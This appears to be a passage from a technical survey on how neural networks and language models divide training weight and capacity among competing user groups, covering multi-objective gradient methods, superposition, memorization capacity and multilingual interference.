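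CAGrad, the method of Liu and colleagues, stays close to the combined gradient and looks for the step that does the most for whichever group gains least:

$$\max_d\, \min_u\; g_u \cdot d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert d - g \rVert \le c\,\lVert g \rVert.$$

The setting $c$ limits how far the step $d$ can depart from $g$. With $c = 0.4$ and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the step in the example lowers A's loss by $0.51\eta$ and leaves B's almost unchanged. Liu and colleagues prove that if $c$ is below 1, training still approaches a stationary point of the average loss. CAGrad thus protects B during training without giving it more weight in the final objective. For the groups that want 0 and 1, CAGrad ends at 0.2, as ordinary training does.

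Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, treat each step as a negotiation. Each group's gain from a step $d$ is $g_u \cdot d$, and if the groups fail to agree, the parameters stay where they are. Their method, Nash-MTL, picks the step of limited length that maximizes

$$\sum_u \log(g_u \cdot d),$$

a solution that the mathematician John Nash derived from a few conditions on fair bargains. The step has the form $\sum_u \alpha_u g_u$, where the positive numbers $\alpha_u$ satisfy

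$$\alpha_u \lVert g_u \rVert^2 + \sum_{v \ne u} \alpha_v\, g_v \cdot g_u = \frac{1}{\alpha_u}.$$

If the other groups' gradients work against group $u$, its $\alpha_u$ rises to compensate.

One of Nash's conditions is that multiplying a group's loss by a constant must not change the bargain. This prevents a group from dominating because its loss comes in larger units, but it also cancels the training weights, so a group with 80% of the data gets no more bargaining power than a group with 20%. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) puts a separate weight on each logarithm, which would let a developer take group size into account.

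| Update | A's loss | B's loss | Relative weights of $g_A$ and $g_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.8 and 0.2 | $-0.68\eta$ | $+0.28\eta$ | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.4$ | $-0.51\eta$ | about 0 | 0.63 and 0.37 |
| PCGrad | $-0.51\eta$ | $-0.13\eta$ | 0.575 and 0.425 |
| Equal weights (Nash-MTL takes the same direction) | $-0.20\eta$ | $-0.20\eta$ | 0.50 and 0.50 |

The last column shows that each method amounts to a weighted sum with different weights. The special methods recompute the weights at every step.

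Navon and colleagues used Nash-MTL to train one network to predict several chemical properties of molecules. Training on a plain sum of the losses gave results that were on average 178% worse than training a separate network for each property. Nash-MTL reduced the gap to 62%. But a simpler method that only evened out the scales of the losses reduced it to 78%, so most of the improvement came from making the losses comparable.

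### How well a tuned weighted sum does

If these methods only change the weights, a developer might do as well by choosing good weights once. For convex losses, fixed weights can reach every point on the Pareto frontier, not only the worst-group solution, and no algorithm can do better. Xin and colleagues tested whether this also holds for neural networks that translate English into French and Chinese. They traced a frontier by varying the share of French from 10% to 90%, then compared that frontier with the results of PCGrad and four other specialized methods.

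Every specialized method ended up on the same frontier as the simple weighted sums. In most runs, the weights each method used barely changed during training. Which method looked best depended on how much each language counted in the final score. MGDA, the method CAGrad approaches as $c$ grows, beat PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the score but lost to it when the languages counted equally. A paper that reports only one average can therefore make a different trade-off between groups look like a better algorithm.

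The specialized methods also slow training, because most need a separate gradient for each task. In Xin and colleagues' tests, this cut training speed from about 12 steps a second to about 5. Using the same time to train a deeper network improved results in both languages.

Kurin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by adding up the losses without tuning their weights and using standard precautions against overfitting. No specialized method consistently did better on three image benchmarks and a set of simulated robot tasks. One of those methods, PCGrad, took about 35 times as long as adding up the losses for each pass through the face data.

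Yu and colleagues had reported a large advantage for PCGrad on the robot tasks. Kurin and colleagues think the plain sum did badly in that comparison because the tasks' rewards were not on a common scale. When they rescaled the rewards to match, the advantage disappeared.

The two critiques disagree about why the earlier gains appeared. Kurin and colleagues argue that the specialized methods reduce overfitting, just as the precautions in their own study do. Xin and colleagues think the methods pick different points on the same trade-off frontier and that researchers compared them with poorly tuned baselines. The Romanian results favour the second explanation, since the specialized methods gave the two languages nearly equal weight and did worse on new text than the best fixed mix.

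Neither group tested CAGrad or Nash-MTL in these comparisons, and Kurin and colleagues acknowledge that a plain sum may fail in other settings. Still, anyone who claims to have reduced conflict between users should first show that well-chosen fixed weights cannot do the same.

### Conflicting preferences in language models

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies CAGrad to direct preference optimization. One of its datasets contains 92,858 pairs of summaries. The first objective favours the summary people judged better, and the second favours the shorter one. In 60% of the pairs, the two objectives favour opposite summaries. A user sets the weight of each objective, for instance 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for brevity.

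Ordinary CAGrad tends to upset this balance. It adds a correction to the combined gradient, made from a mixture of the two objectives' gradients. Chen and colleagues found that when the objectives had weights of 0.8 and 0.2, this mixture gave a large coefficient to the lower-weighted one. This happens because CAGrad is designed to help whichever objective gains least, even if the user has asked for less of it. The gradients of large language models are also noisy, which makes an excessive correction more likely.

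Their method, RACO, therefore caps each coefficient at the user's weight for that objective. If the coefficients are 0.4 for quality and 0.6 for brevity, and the user's weight for brevity is 0.2, the cap lowers the brevity coefficient to 0.2 and leaves the quality coefficient at 0.4. The correction stays the same length but points more towards quality. The cap changes nothing when the correction consists of a single gradient, as it does for groups A and B above. In the experiments, the cap helped most at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and made little difference when the weights were equal.

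On two language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B, RACO gave a better range of trade-offs between quality and brevity than a weighted sum of the two losses. With quality weighted 0.8, the weighted sum improved quality but worsened brevity, while RACO improved both. In a second experiment, on helpfulness and harmlessness, RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons with other methods when helpfulness was weighted 0.8, as judged by GPT-5.1. At lower helpfulness weights RACO sometimes lost, and in one case it won only 43% of comparisons.

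These results seem to contradict the case for the weighted sum, but Chen and colleagues prove that RACO settles only at stationary points of the same weighted loss that ordinary training minimizes. Its advantage must therefore come from reaching a better stationary point or from being further along when training stops. They also tuned $c$ for each family of models, so the comparison is convincing only if the weighted sum was tuned as carefully.

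RACO balances objectives within one set of preferences. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) also addresses conflict between users. Each client has its own weights for objectives such as helpfulness and honesty, but only 20 examples of feedback. The clients jointly train a starting point for a small model that adjusts a chatbot's answers, and each client then adapts its own copy. Averaging the clients' updates carries the same risk as combining $g_A$ and $g_B$, because the other clients' updates can harm a client more than its own update helps.

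Their method, APO, reduces this risk by training separate starting points for groups of compatible clients. For each client, it multiplies the loss on each objective by the client's weight for that objective, then ranks the objectives by the result. It groups clients with the same ranking and may then split those groups further. Within a group, each client's update may make some objectives worse for a while, but not the one most urgent for that client.

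With Llama-3.2-3B and the UltraFeedback dataset, APO's average score was 0.79, compared with 0.74 for one starting point for everyone. The grouping rule contributed little. When Yang and colleagues grouped clients by their stated weights instead, the score fell only to 0.77, and two of the eight groups did better.

Yang and colleagues also compared sharing with training alone. In a preliminary test with 15 clients, a jointly trained starting point raised a measure of the range and quality of the available trade-offs from 0.73 to 0.82. Each client had so little data that the benefit of learning from others outweighed the conflict with them.

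### Pooling users who have nothing in common

If users share no preferences, one user's feedback doesn't help predict another's, so pooling their feedback can make the model worse but can improve it only by chance. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, included such a population as a negative control. In their main experiment, a chatbot tutor answers each question in two of six teaching styles, and the student picks one of the answers. After 24 questions the next student arrives, and the system can use what it learned from earlier students.

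A language model played the students, so the choices are not those of real people. The system also doesn't change the chatbot's parameters and learns only a small model of who prefers which style. The study therefore tests whether one user's feedback can cause a system to get another user's preferences wrong, but it does not directly test gradient conflict inside a large network.

Puech and colleagues measure regret, which is how far the displayed answers fall short of the student's favourite, and subtract the part no system could avoid. When students had some preferences in common, their method, CODuel, had 23% to 26% less of this excess regret than a version that learned about each student from scratch.

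Cruder pooling had mixed effects. When the students followed eight sharply different profiles, a single preference model for all of them removed 17% of the excess regret of random choices, while learning about each student separately removed 30%. When each student instead combined traits from a common list, the single model did slightly better, removing 31% to 33% compared with 27% to 28% for separate learning.

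For the negative control, Puech and colleagues ran a purely numerical simulation of 300 users with independent random preferences. All the rival methods that pooled information across users did worse than learning each user's preferences separately, with 48% to 207% more excess regret. These methods treated earlier users' choices as evidence about each newcomer, although their preferences were unrelated.

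CODuel avoids most of this harm by checking after each session whether the pooled model predicted past users' choices better than a separate model did, and using the pooled model only if so. In the simulation, excess regret stayed within 1% of separate learning with this check, but was 13% higher without it.

Pooling did less harm in a second control, in which Puech and colleagues shuffled the labels of the teaching styles separately for each simulated student. A liking for worked examples in one student might then appear as a liking for proofs in another. Even without the check, CODuel's excess regret was 0.7% higher than with separate learning, a difference that could be due to chance. CODuel keeps updating its estimate as each student makes choices, which limits how long a wrong first guess can cause harm, but it also did this in the numerical simulation. The harm from pooling therefore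 depends on more than whether users agree.

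## How a network divides limited capacity among features

When a network is too small to serve every user group fully, what it learns for one group uses capacity that it could have used for another. Training, rather than a person, determines how this capacity is divided, and a simple model of a network shows how this happens.

### Features and the directions that store them

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers whose length is the layer's width. Researchers often describe this list in terms of features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in Finnish" or "the user wants a short answer". In the simplest account, the network stores feature $i$ by adding a vector $W_i$ to the list whenever the feature is present. Later layers detect the feature by measuring how far the list points in the direction of $W_i$.

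Features whose vectors are at right angles don't interfere with each other, but a layer of width 1,000 has room for only 1,000 such vectors. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their vectors overlap. This causes crosstalk, in which the presence of one feature also produces a faint false signal for every feature whose vector overlaps with it.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed how tiny networks divide limited capacity when they have to pass several features through two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of vectors, with the vectors in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

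### The equal-marginal-value rule

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including $i$. A feature whose vector is at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two equally long vectors in opposite directions have 1/2 each, and three equally long vectors spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane have 2/3 each. A feature with no vector has a capacity of 0. The capacities add up to at most $D$, the number of dimensions.

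Suppose that giving a feature more capacity always lowers the loss $L$, so the best allocation uses all $D$ dimensions. The marginal loss reduction, $-\partial L/\partial C_i$, is how fast the loss falls as feature $i$ gains capacity. If it is larger for feature $i$ than for feature $j$, moving a little capacity from $j$ to $i$ lowers the loss. At the minimum no such move can help, so there is a common threshold $\lambda$ with

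$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i}\;\begin{cases} \le \lambda & \text{if } C_i = 0,\\ = \lambda & \text{if } 0 < C_i < 1,\\ \ge \lambda & \text{if } C_i = 1.\end{cases}$$

A network gives a feature no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss less than it would elsewhere. It gives the feature a full dimension if adding capacity keeps reducing the loss more than it would elsewhere until no crosstalk remains. A planner dividing a budget between people to maximize welfare would follow a similar rule.

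### A worked example

Scherlis and colleagues apply the rule to a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares. With two features, the wanted output is $v_1x_1^2 + v_2x_2^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the network has only one dimension, all it can compute is

$$(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)^2 + b = w_1^2x_1^2 + w_2^2x_2^2 + 2w_1w_2x_1x_2 + b.$$

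The product $x_1x_2$ is crosstalk, since it does not occur in the wanted output. Writing $s_i$ for $w_i^2$ and choosing the best constant $b$, the average squared error is

$$L = (\kappa - 1)\big[(s_1 - v_1)^2 + (s_2 - v_2)^2\big] + 4s_1s_2.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, the average of $x_i^4$. It is high for an input that is usually near zero and occasionally large.

When the kurtosis is 5 and the importances are 1 and 0.6, setting the derivatives of $L$ to zero gives $2s_1 + s_2 = 2$ and $s_1 + 2s_2 = 1.2$, so $s_1 \approx 0.93$ and $s_2 \approx 0.13$. In one dimension the capacity formula reduces to $s_i/(s_1+s_2)$, so the capacities are 0.875 and 0.125. The second feature is 60% as important as the first but gets one seventh as much capacity.

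For this model, Scherlis and colleagues use $\lambda$ for the ratio $s_i/C_i$, which is about 1.07 for both features. The marginal loss reduction is $2\lambda^2$, or about 2.28 for both, which satisfies the rule. Ignoring the second feature gives a loss of 1.44, and sharing the dimension lowers it only slightly, to 1.39.

If the second feature's importance drops to 0.5, its capacity falls to zero. With a kurtosis of 5, the marginal loss reduction is $8v_i^2/(1+C_i)^2$. For the first feature, it falls from 8 to 2 as capacity rises from 0 to 1. For a second feature with importance 0.6, it starts at 2.88, so moving a little capacity to it from the first feature lowers the loss. With importance 0.5, it starts at exactly 2, so the first feature keeps the whole dimension.

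### Why sparse features share

A feature is sparse if it is absent from most inputs. When two features share a dimension, crosstalk between them does harm only if both are present. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present in only one input in 10,000, so sharing the dimension does little harm.

Kurtosis captures this effect. For a feature that is sometimes absent and otherwise takes values spread evenly around zero, Scherlis and colleagues calculate a kurtosis of 1.8 divided by the fraction of the time it is present. Their formulas give these capacities for two features sharing one dimension:

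| How often each feature is present | Kurtosis | Importances 1 and 0.6 | Importances 1 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.8 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 36% of the time | 5 | 0.875 and 0.125 | 1 and 0 |
| 1% of the time | 180 | 0.63 and 0.37 | 0.67 and 0.33 |

At a kurtosis of 3 the loss becomes

$$L = 2(s_1+s_2)^2 - 4v_1s_1 - 4v_2s_2 + \text{constant}.$$

The first term depends only on the total of $s_1$ and $s_2$, so it is best to put the whole total into the more important feature. When kurtosis is below 3, each additional unit of capacity reduces the loss more than the last. With a kurtosis of 2, the first feature's marginal loss reduction rises from 0.5 to 2 as its capacity grows. Splitting the dimension would then leave both features in the range where capacity reduces the loss least, so one feature gets all of it.

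In the table, both features are equally rare and their importances stay fixed. If only one feature is rare, it usually contributes less to the average loss. This has an effect like lowering its importance, so the feature can lose its capacity.

### From features to user groups

Scherlis and colleagues wanted to explain why single neurons respond to several unrelated features, and they make no claim about users. Applying their rule to user groups is an interpretation, though the algebra is short. If the loss is the average $\sum_u p_u L_u$ over groups with data shares $p_u$, the marginal loss reduction for feature $i$ is

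$$\sum_u p_u \left(-\frac{\partial L_u}{\partial C_i}\right).$$

Suppose only Finnish speakers need the feature that tracks Finnish case endings, and they supply 0.5% of the data. The feature gets capacity only if the first small amount would lower their loss at a rate above $200\lambda$. For a feature that helps every group equally, the rate for each group only has to exceed $\lambda$. A feature that serves a rare need, or one the developer weights lightly, may therefore get no capacity, even if it matters a great deal to the people who need it.

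However, most features are useful to more than one group. Finnish speakers also need arithmetic, chemistry and the ability to follow instructions, and everyone else's data helps secure capacity for those. The rule therefore predicts that a small group will lose out on features that only it needs, but it is a poor guide to how well the model serves that group overall.

### Rare knowledge in language models

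The closest test in language models is in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers mixed web text with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the data or less. It began to learn them steadily only when their share rose above 30%. Longer training hardly helped, and at a 20% share the model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

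Gu and colleagues explain how a model divides its capacity between biographies and web text by comparing how much one more stored bit about each would lower the average loss. For the biographies, the reduction is proportional to how often the model needs that bit. For web text, the reduction shrinks as the model learns more of it. An ideal learner uses all its capacity on web text until another bit about web text lowers the loss no more than a bit about the biographies would.

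If this is right, the number of different facts in a dataset should matter as well as the dataset's share of the training data. Gu and colleagues removed half of a set of 1.28 million biographies but kept the biographies' share of the training data fixed, so each remaining biography appeared twice as often. Accuracy in a 410-million-parameter model rose from near zero to 37%. By analogy, a group whose members all need different things could get less from a model than a more uniform group with the same share of the data.

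The threshold was sharp partly because all the biographies were equally frequent and equally hard to learn. Gu and colleagues expect a more gradual decline in real data, where some facts are easier or more common than others. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) found this kind of gradual decline when they asked 38 language models for scholarly references on 24 topics. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for whether it was real, accurate and relevant. In 37 of the models, scores tended to be higher on topics with more published work.

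Even the best of these models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 publications in the database Smith and colleagues used. Many failures were partial, such as a real paper with the wrong year or journal. Smith and colleagues could not vary the training data, so the link between a topic's frequency and its score is a correlation. Limited capacity would explain it, but so would too few training examples.

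### Superposition in trained networks

Larger toy models show that a network can drop some features and keep others even when all are equally important. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained networks to compress 10,000 features, of which about 50 were present at a time. All the features were equally frequent and counted equally in the loss, but in narrow networks they split into two groups, one with vectors of ordinary length and one with vectors close to zero. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the network represented the rare ones last and gave the frequent ones more room.

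Real language models seem less likely to drop features entirely. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*) examined the output layers of four families of open models, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. A vocabulary can have more than 50,000 tokens, while the layers have at most a few thousand dimensions. They conclude that the models represent all the tokens, using vectors that overlap, though less so in wider models. A rare token is therefore subject to crosstalk but still has a vector. Tokens are much simpler than most of what users need, so this result doesn't rule out a model failing to represent a rare skill at all.

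In Liu and colleagues' own toy networks, the number of features with vectors also depended on weight decay, a routine training setting that shrinks parameters slightly at each step. Networks with strong weight decay kept only the most frequent features, while those with weak weight decay kept nearly all of them. A developer who changes this setting for technical reasons could therefore change which rare features the network keeps, even if the data and training weights stay the same.

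Measuring superposition inside a model is harder, because nobody has a list of its features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, first use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity down into many candidate features. They then calculate the share $p_i$ of total activity that each feature accounts for, and define the number of effective features as

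$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

$F$ is 100 if 100 features are equally active, and much lower if a few of them dominate. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, one early layer had about 20 times as many effective features as neurons. Bereska and colleagues caution that absolute counts depend on the autoencoder's setup, so comparisons between layers or models are more reliable. The measure also gives little weight to rarely active features, so it is almost no help in judging whether a rare need has any capacity.

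Shared neurons do not prove that a network is short of capacity. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which single neurons came to respond to several features by accident, although the network had enough capacity to keep the features apart.

### How many bits a parameter holds

Another approach is to measure a network's total capacity in bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so the models could lower their loss only by memorizing. They then calculated how many bits they saved by using the trained model to compress the strings. As the dataset grew, this number rose and then leveled off at the model's capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. Increasing the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity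 only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

If that figure holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can memorize about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, almost 2,000 times as much. Much of that text is repetitive or predictable, so the model does not need to memorize it word for word, but it cannot keep every detail.

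Other estimates are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels instead of random strings and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter in networks that memorized between 1,560 and 49,920 random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France". They also describe an earlier study by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100.

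Basareh and colleagues dispute the common view that a network needs parameters in proportion to the number of facts it stores. In their tests, the width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But they gave every person or place its own vector in a vocabulary table, and in the largest test this table held 99% of all parameters. With the table included, the bits stored per parameter levelled off at around 2, so the networks still needed more parameters to store more facts.

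These figures don't show how many users a model can serve, because random facts have nothing in common, whereas users' needs overlap, and a network can save room by storing shared knowledge once. Whether it does so depends on training. Basareh and colleagues also tested facts with a pattern, such as sibling relations, where knowing that Ann is Ben's sibling means knowing that Ben is Ann's. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the networks needed as much width for these facts as for random ones. When they also tuned other settings, including weight decay, the networks needed less width for the patterned facts.

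The equal-marginal-value rule describes a network at the minimum of its loss, but ordinary training may end well above that minimum. Two groups may then compete for capacity that better training would have freed for both.

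## Languages as a measured case of competition between user populations

The best measurements of competition between user groups come from languages. A developer can usually tell which language a text is in, so it is easy to compute each language's loss separately, change its share of the data or train a model on that language alone. Researchers have done this with thousands of models. Adding languages to a model of fixed size tends to improve performance at first, especially on languages with little text, and then to reduce it, a pattern called the curse of multilinguality.

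### The first measurements

The term comes from *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), in which Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues built XLM-R, a model that learns by filling in hidden words in text from 100 languages. While designing it, they trained models of the same size on 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages and tested whether each could tell if one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy rose between 7 and 15 languages, mainly for languages with little text, such as Swahili and Urdu, but fell for all languages beyond 15. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

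A wider network recovered some of the loss. When Conneau and colleagues increased the width from 768 to 960, a model trained on 30 languages matched the one trained on 7. A model trained on 100 languages still fell short at a width of 1,152, which they attribute to the vocabulary, the fixed list of word fragments a model reads and writes. All their models had 150,000 fragments, so each language got fewer as the number of languages grew, and its words broke into more pieces. Enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 fragments raised average accuracy by 2.8%, even though the rest of the network had to shrink to keep the total parameter count the same.

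The experiment does not isolate the effect of sharing parameters, because each added language also reduced the amount of training on the others. Later studies controlled for this.

### Which languages gain and which lose

In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained 1,989 single-language models covering 252 languages, and 8,454 multilingual ones. Each multilingual model was trained on 1 million to 1 billion tokens of text in a target language, plus up to 1 billion tokens from ten other languages. The target language kept all its own text and its own vocabulary, so any rise in its loss was interference from the added languages.

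Chang and colleagues converted each loss into an estimate of how much text in the target language a single-language model of the same size would need to do equally well. For languages with 1 million tokens, the best mixtures helped as much as having 33% more text in the target language. For languages with 1 billion tokens, adding another billion from other languages hurt as much as removing 63% of the target-language text in the largest models, which had about 45 million parameters, and 88% in the smallest, which had about 9 million.

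Adding similar languages gave languages with little text a gain worth 33% more text, compared with 22% for dissimilar languages. Similar grammar mattered most, and shared vocabulary added little. For languages with plenty of text, however, similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones. If the harm came simply from a shortage of capacity, similar languages should have done less harm, since they should be easier to store together.

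These models were tiny, and the harm shrank as they grew. Shaham and colleagues studied larger translation models, with 11 million to 704 million parameters. In one experiment, English-to-Spanish translation had 15.2 million sentences, a fifth of all training data. Interference with Spanish was severe in the models with 11 million and 44 million parameters and absent at 176 million. At 704 million, training with the other languages clearly improved Spanish translation.

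When Shaham and colleagues cut the Spanish data to a quarter, interference turned into positive transfer at a quarter of the model size. The turning point therefore depended on the number of parameters relative to the amount of data. In small models, more data from other languages made Spanish worse. But in the largest model, with the reduced Spanish data, Spanish loss fell by more than 10% when the other languages supplied 32 times as much data as Spanish.

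The number of languages made little difference once the amount of non-Spanish data was fixed. Dividing that data among 14 languages instead of one helped slightly when Spanish had only 118,000 examples and hardly mattered when it had all 15.2 million. Whether the other language was French or Chinese also mattered mainly when Spanish data was scarce. When the models translated into English, so that all the language pairs shared an output language, only the smallest model showed interference.

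All the models trained for at most 100,000 steps, so a language with a small data share got fewer training updates than it would have had in a model trained on it alone. This may account for some of the harm in the small models, though the largest models improved despite it.

### Sampling rules as training weights

The amount of text available differs enormously between languages, so developers of multilingual models rarely leave the data shares as they find them. The usual adjustment is temperature sampling. If language $u$ has $n_u$ examples, its share of the training becomes

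$$q_u = \frac{n_u^{1/T}}{\sum_v n_v^{1/T}}.$$

At a temperature $T$ of 1, the languages' shares match their proportions in the available data. Raising $T$ moves the shares closer to equal. In the data that Shaham and colleagues used, Czech had 51.8 million examples and Gujarati had 156,000. The table shows how temperature affects these two languages.

| Temperature | Czech examples per Gujarati example in training | How often each Gujarati example appears relative to each Czech one |
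|---|---|---|
| 1 | 332 | equally often |
| 2 | 18 | 18 times |
| 3.3 | 6 | 57 times |
| 5 | 3 | 104 times |

Conneau and colleagues chose a setting equivalent to a temperature of about 3.3, which gave the best overall performance. Lower temperatures improved results in English and French but worsened them in Swahili and Urdu. Translation researchers had mostly used 5, but the larger models of Shaham and colleagues often did better at 1 or 2. A temperature of 5 repeats a small dataset many times, and the model learns less from each repetition.

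UniMax, proposed by Chung and colleagues in 2023, limits this repetition. It divides the training tokens as evenly as possible among languages but caps the number of passes over any language's text. If three languages have 100 million, 40 million and 5 million tokens, and training uses 90 million in total with a cap of two passes, the smallest language gets 10 million tokens and the other two get 40 million each.

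In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) list the shares they used when applying UniMax to more than 400 languages. English got 5%, and several dozen other languages got 1.42% each. Swahili had too little text for an equal share and got 0.72%, while Yoruba got 0.06%.

Developers openly choose these shares as training weights. A temperature of 1 gives every piece of text equal weight, and equal shares give every language equal weight, but neither rule gives every speaker equal weight. Icelandic and Hindi both got 1.42%, although Icelandic has fewer than half a million speakers and Hindi has hundreds of millions. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers, but its weight is low because little Yoruba text is available and repeating it has limited value.

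### The transfer matrix in ATLAS

ATLAS is the largest public study of how languages affect each other in a shared model. Longpre and colleagues carried out 774 training runs on web text, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, and measured the results in 48 languages.

One part of the study asks how much learning one language helps or hurts another. Longpre and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on a single target language for 42 billion tokens. They then trained a second model of the same size on an equal mix of that language and a source language, and counted how many tokens it needed to reach the same loss in the target language. If the numbers of tokens are $d_{\text{mono}}$ and $d_{\text{bi}}$, the transfer score is

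$$2 - \frac{d_{\text{bi}}}{d_{\text{mono}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the bilingual model needed twice as many tokens in total, and so the same amount of target-language text. A score of −0.3 means it needed 2.3 times as many in total, or 15% more target-language text. A positive score means training on the source language reduced the amount of target-language text needed.

Language pairs scored −0.23 on average when they shared a script and −0.39 when they did not. Sharing a model with one other language therefore slowed learning on average, even in models much larger than those of Chang and colleagues. Some partners were helpful, though. English was among the five most helpful sources for 19 of 30 target languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. In a summary of the study, also titled *ATLAS*, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) note that Norwegian gains most from Swedish and German, and Malay from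 Indonesian. Urdu and Pashto interfered with all the other languages in the comparison.

The benefit often went only one way. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A, with a correlation of −0.11. French and Spanish helped each other about equally, as did Russian and Ukrainian, but Chinese and Farsi had very unequal effects on each other, as did Russian and Vietnamese. Developers therefore cannot assume that when one group benefits from sharing, the other does too.

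The full matrix has 1,444 scores, but Longpre and colleagues measured fewer than a hundred directly. They estimated the rest with a statistical model, using the results of training a multilingual model further on one language at a time. In tests on measured pairs, the estimates explained 85% of the variation. The estimates are good enough to show broad patterns, but an individual score could be wrong.

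As models grew, the scores of harmful pairs moved closer to zero and helpful pairs became slightly more helpful. Longer training did much less to change which pairs helped or hurt each other.

### What it costs to add languages

Longpre and colleagues also trained models on 4 to 50 languages and fitted a formula for a language's loss:

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}.$$

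Here $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens per language. $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss due to limited model size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants fitted to the runs.

Longpre and colleagues estimate the two exponents on $K$, which describe the effects of sharing, as $\phi = 0.11$ and $\psi = -0.04$. As $K$ grows, the loss due to limited model size therefore rises because languages compete for parameters, while the loss due to limited data falls because the model learns about each language from the others.

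Suppose a developer goes from $K$ languages to $4K$. With the same model size and the same number of tokens per language, the size term rises by a factor of $4^{0.11} \approx 1.16$ and the data term changes by a factor of $4^{-0.04} \approx 0.95$. To restore both terms to their old values, the developer needs

$$\frac{N'}{N} = 4^{\phi/\alpha} \approx 1.4, \qquad \frac{D'}{D} = 4^{\psi/\beta} \approx 0.68.$$

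The new model therefore has 1.4 times as many parameters and uses 32% less text per language. Because it covers four times as many languages, its total text is 2.74 times as large. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times total tokens, so it rises by a factor of $1.4 \times 2.74 \approx 3.8$. For twice as many languages, Longpre and Ebrahimi give factors of 1.18 for parameters and 1.66 for total text.

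Training four separate models instead, each for $K$ languages, takes 4 times the original computation and parameters. The shared model saves only about 4% of that training computation but about two thirds of the parameters. Each answer takes more computation to produce because the shared model is 1.4 times as large as each separate one.

The formula also helps explain why studies disagree about the curse. These multipliers imply that $\alpha$ is about 0.45 and $\beta$ about 0.15. If the developer has chosen the combination of model size and data that needs the least compute for a given loss, the data term is about three times as large as the size term. Quadrupling the number of languages raises the size term by 16% and lowers the data term by 5%, so the two changes almost cancel. In a model that is small for its data, the size term makes up more of the loss, and adding languages raises the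 loss. This fits the results of Shaham and colleagues.

If the developer instead keeps the total amount of text fixed, each language gets a quarter as much, and the data term rises by about 16% despite the help from other languages. The size term also rises by 16%. Much of the damage in such experiments therefore comes from having less text in each language.

### Who bears the cost

The formula describes a typical language and treats every added language as the same, although the transfer matrix shows that some help and others interfere. Longpre and colleagues also gave all languages equal shares of the training in these runs and combined the results across languages. They got similar exponents when they fitted the formula to eight languages separately, but the worked case uses one set of exponents for all of them. The formula cannot show which languages do worse when the average stays the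 same.

In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) expanded the training of one model design from 50 languages to 200. Restoring the average loss of the original 50 languages took 1.92 times the original computation, but 32 of them still did worse than before. With 2.32 times the computation, all 50 did at least as well as before, though less might have been enough. The extra computation was therefore about 43% higher when it had to protect every original language instead of their average.

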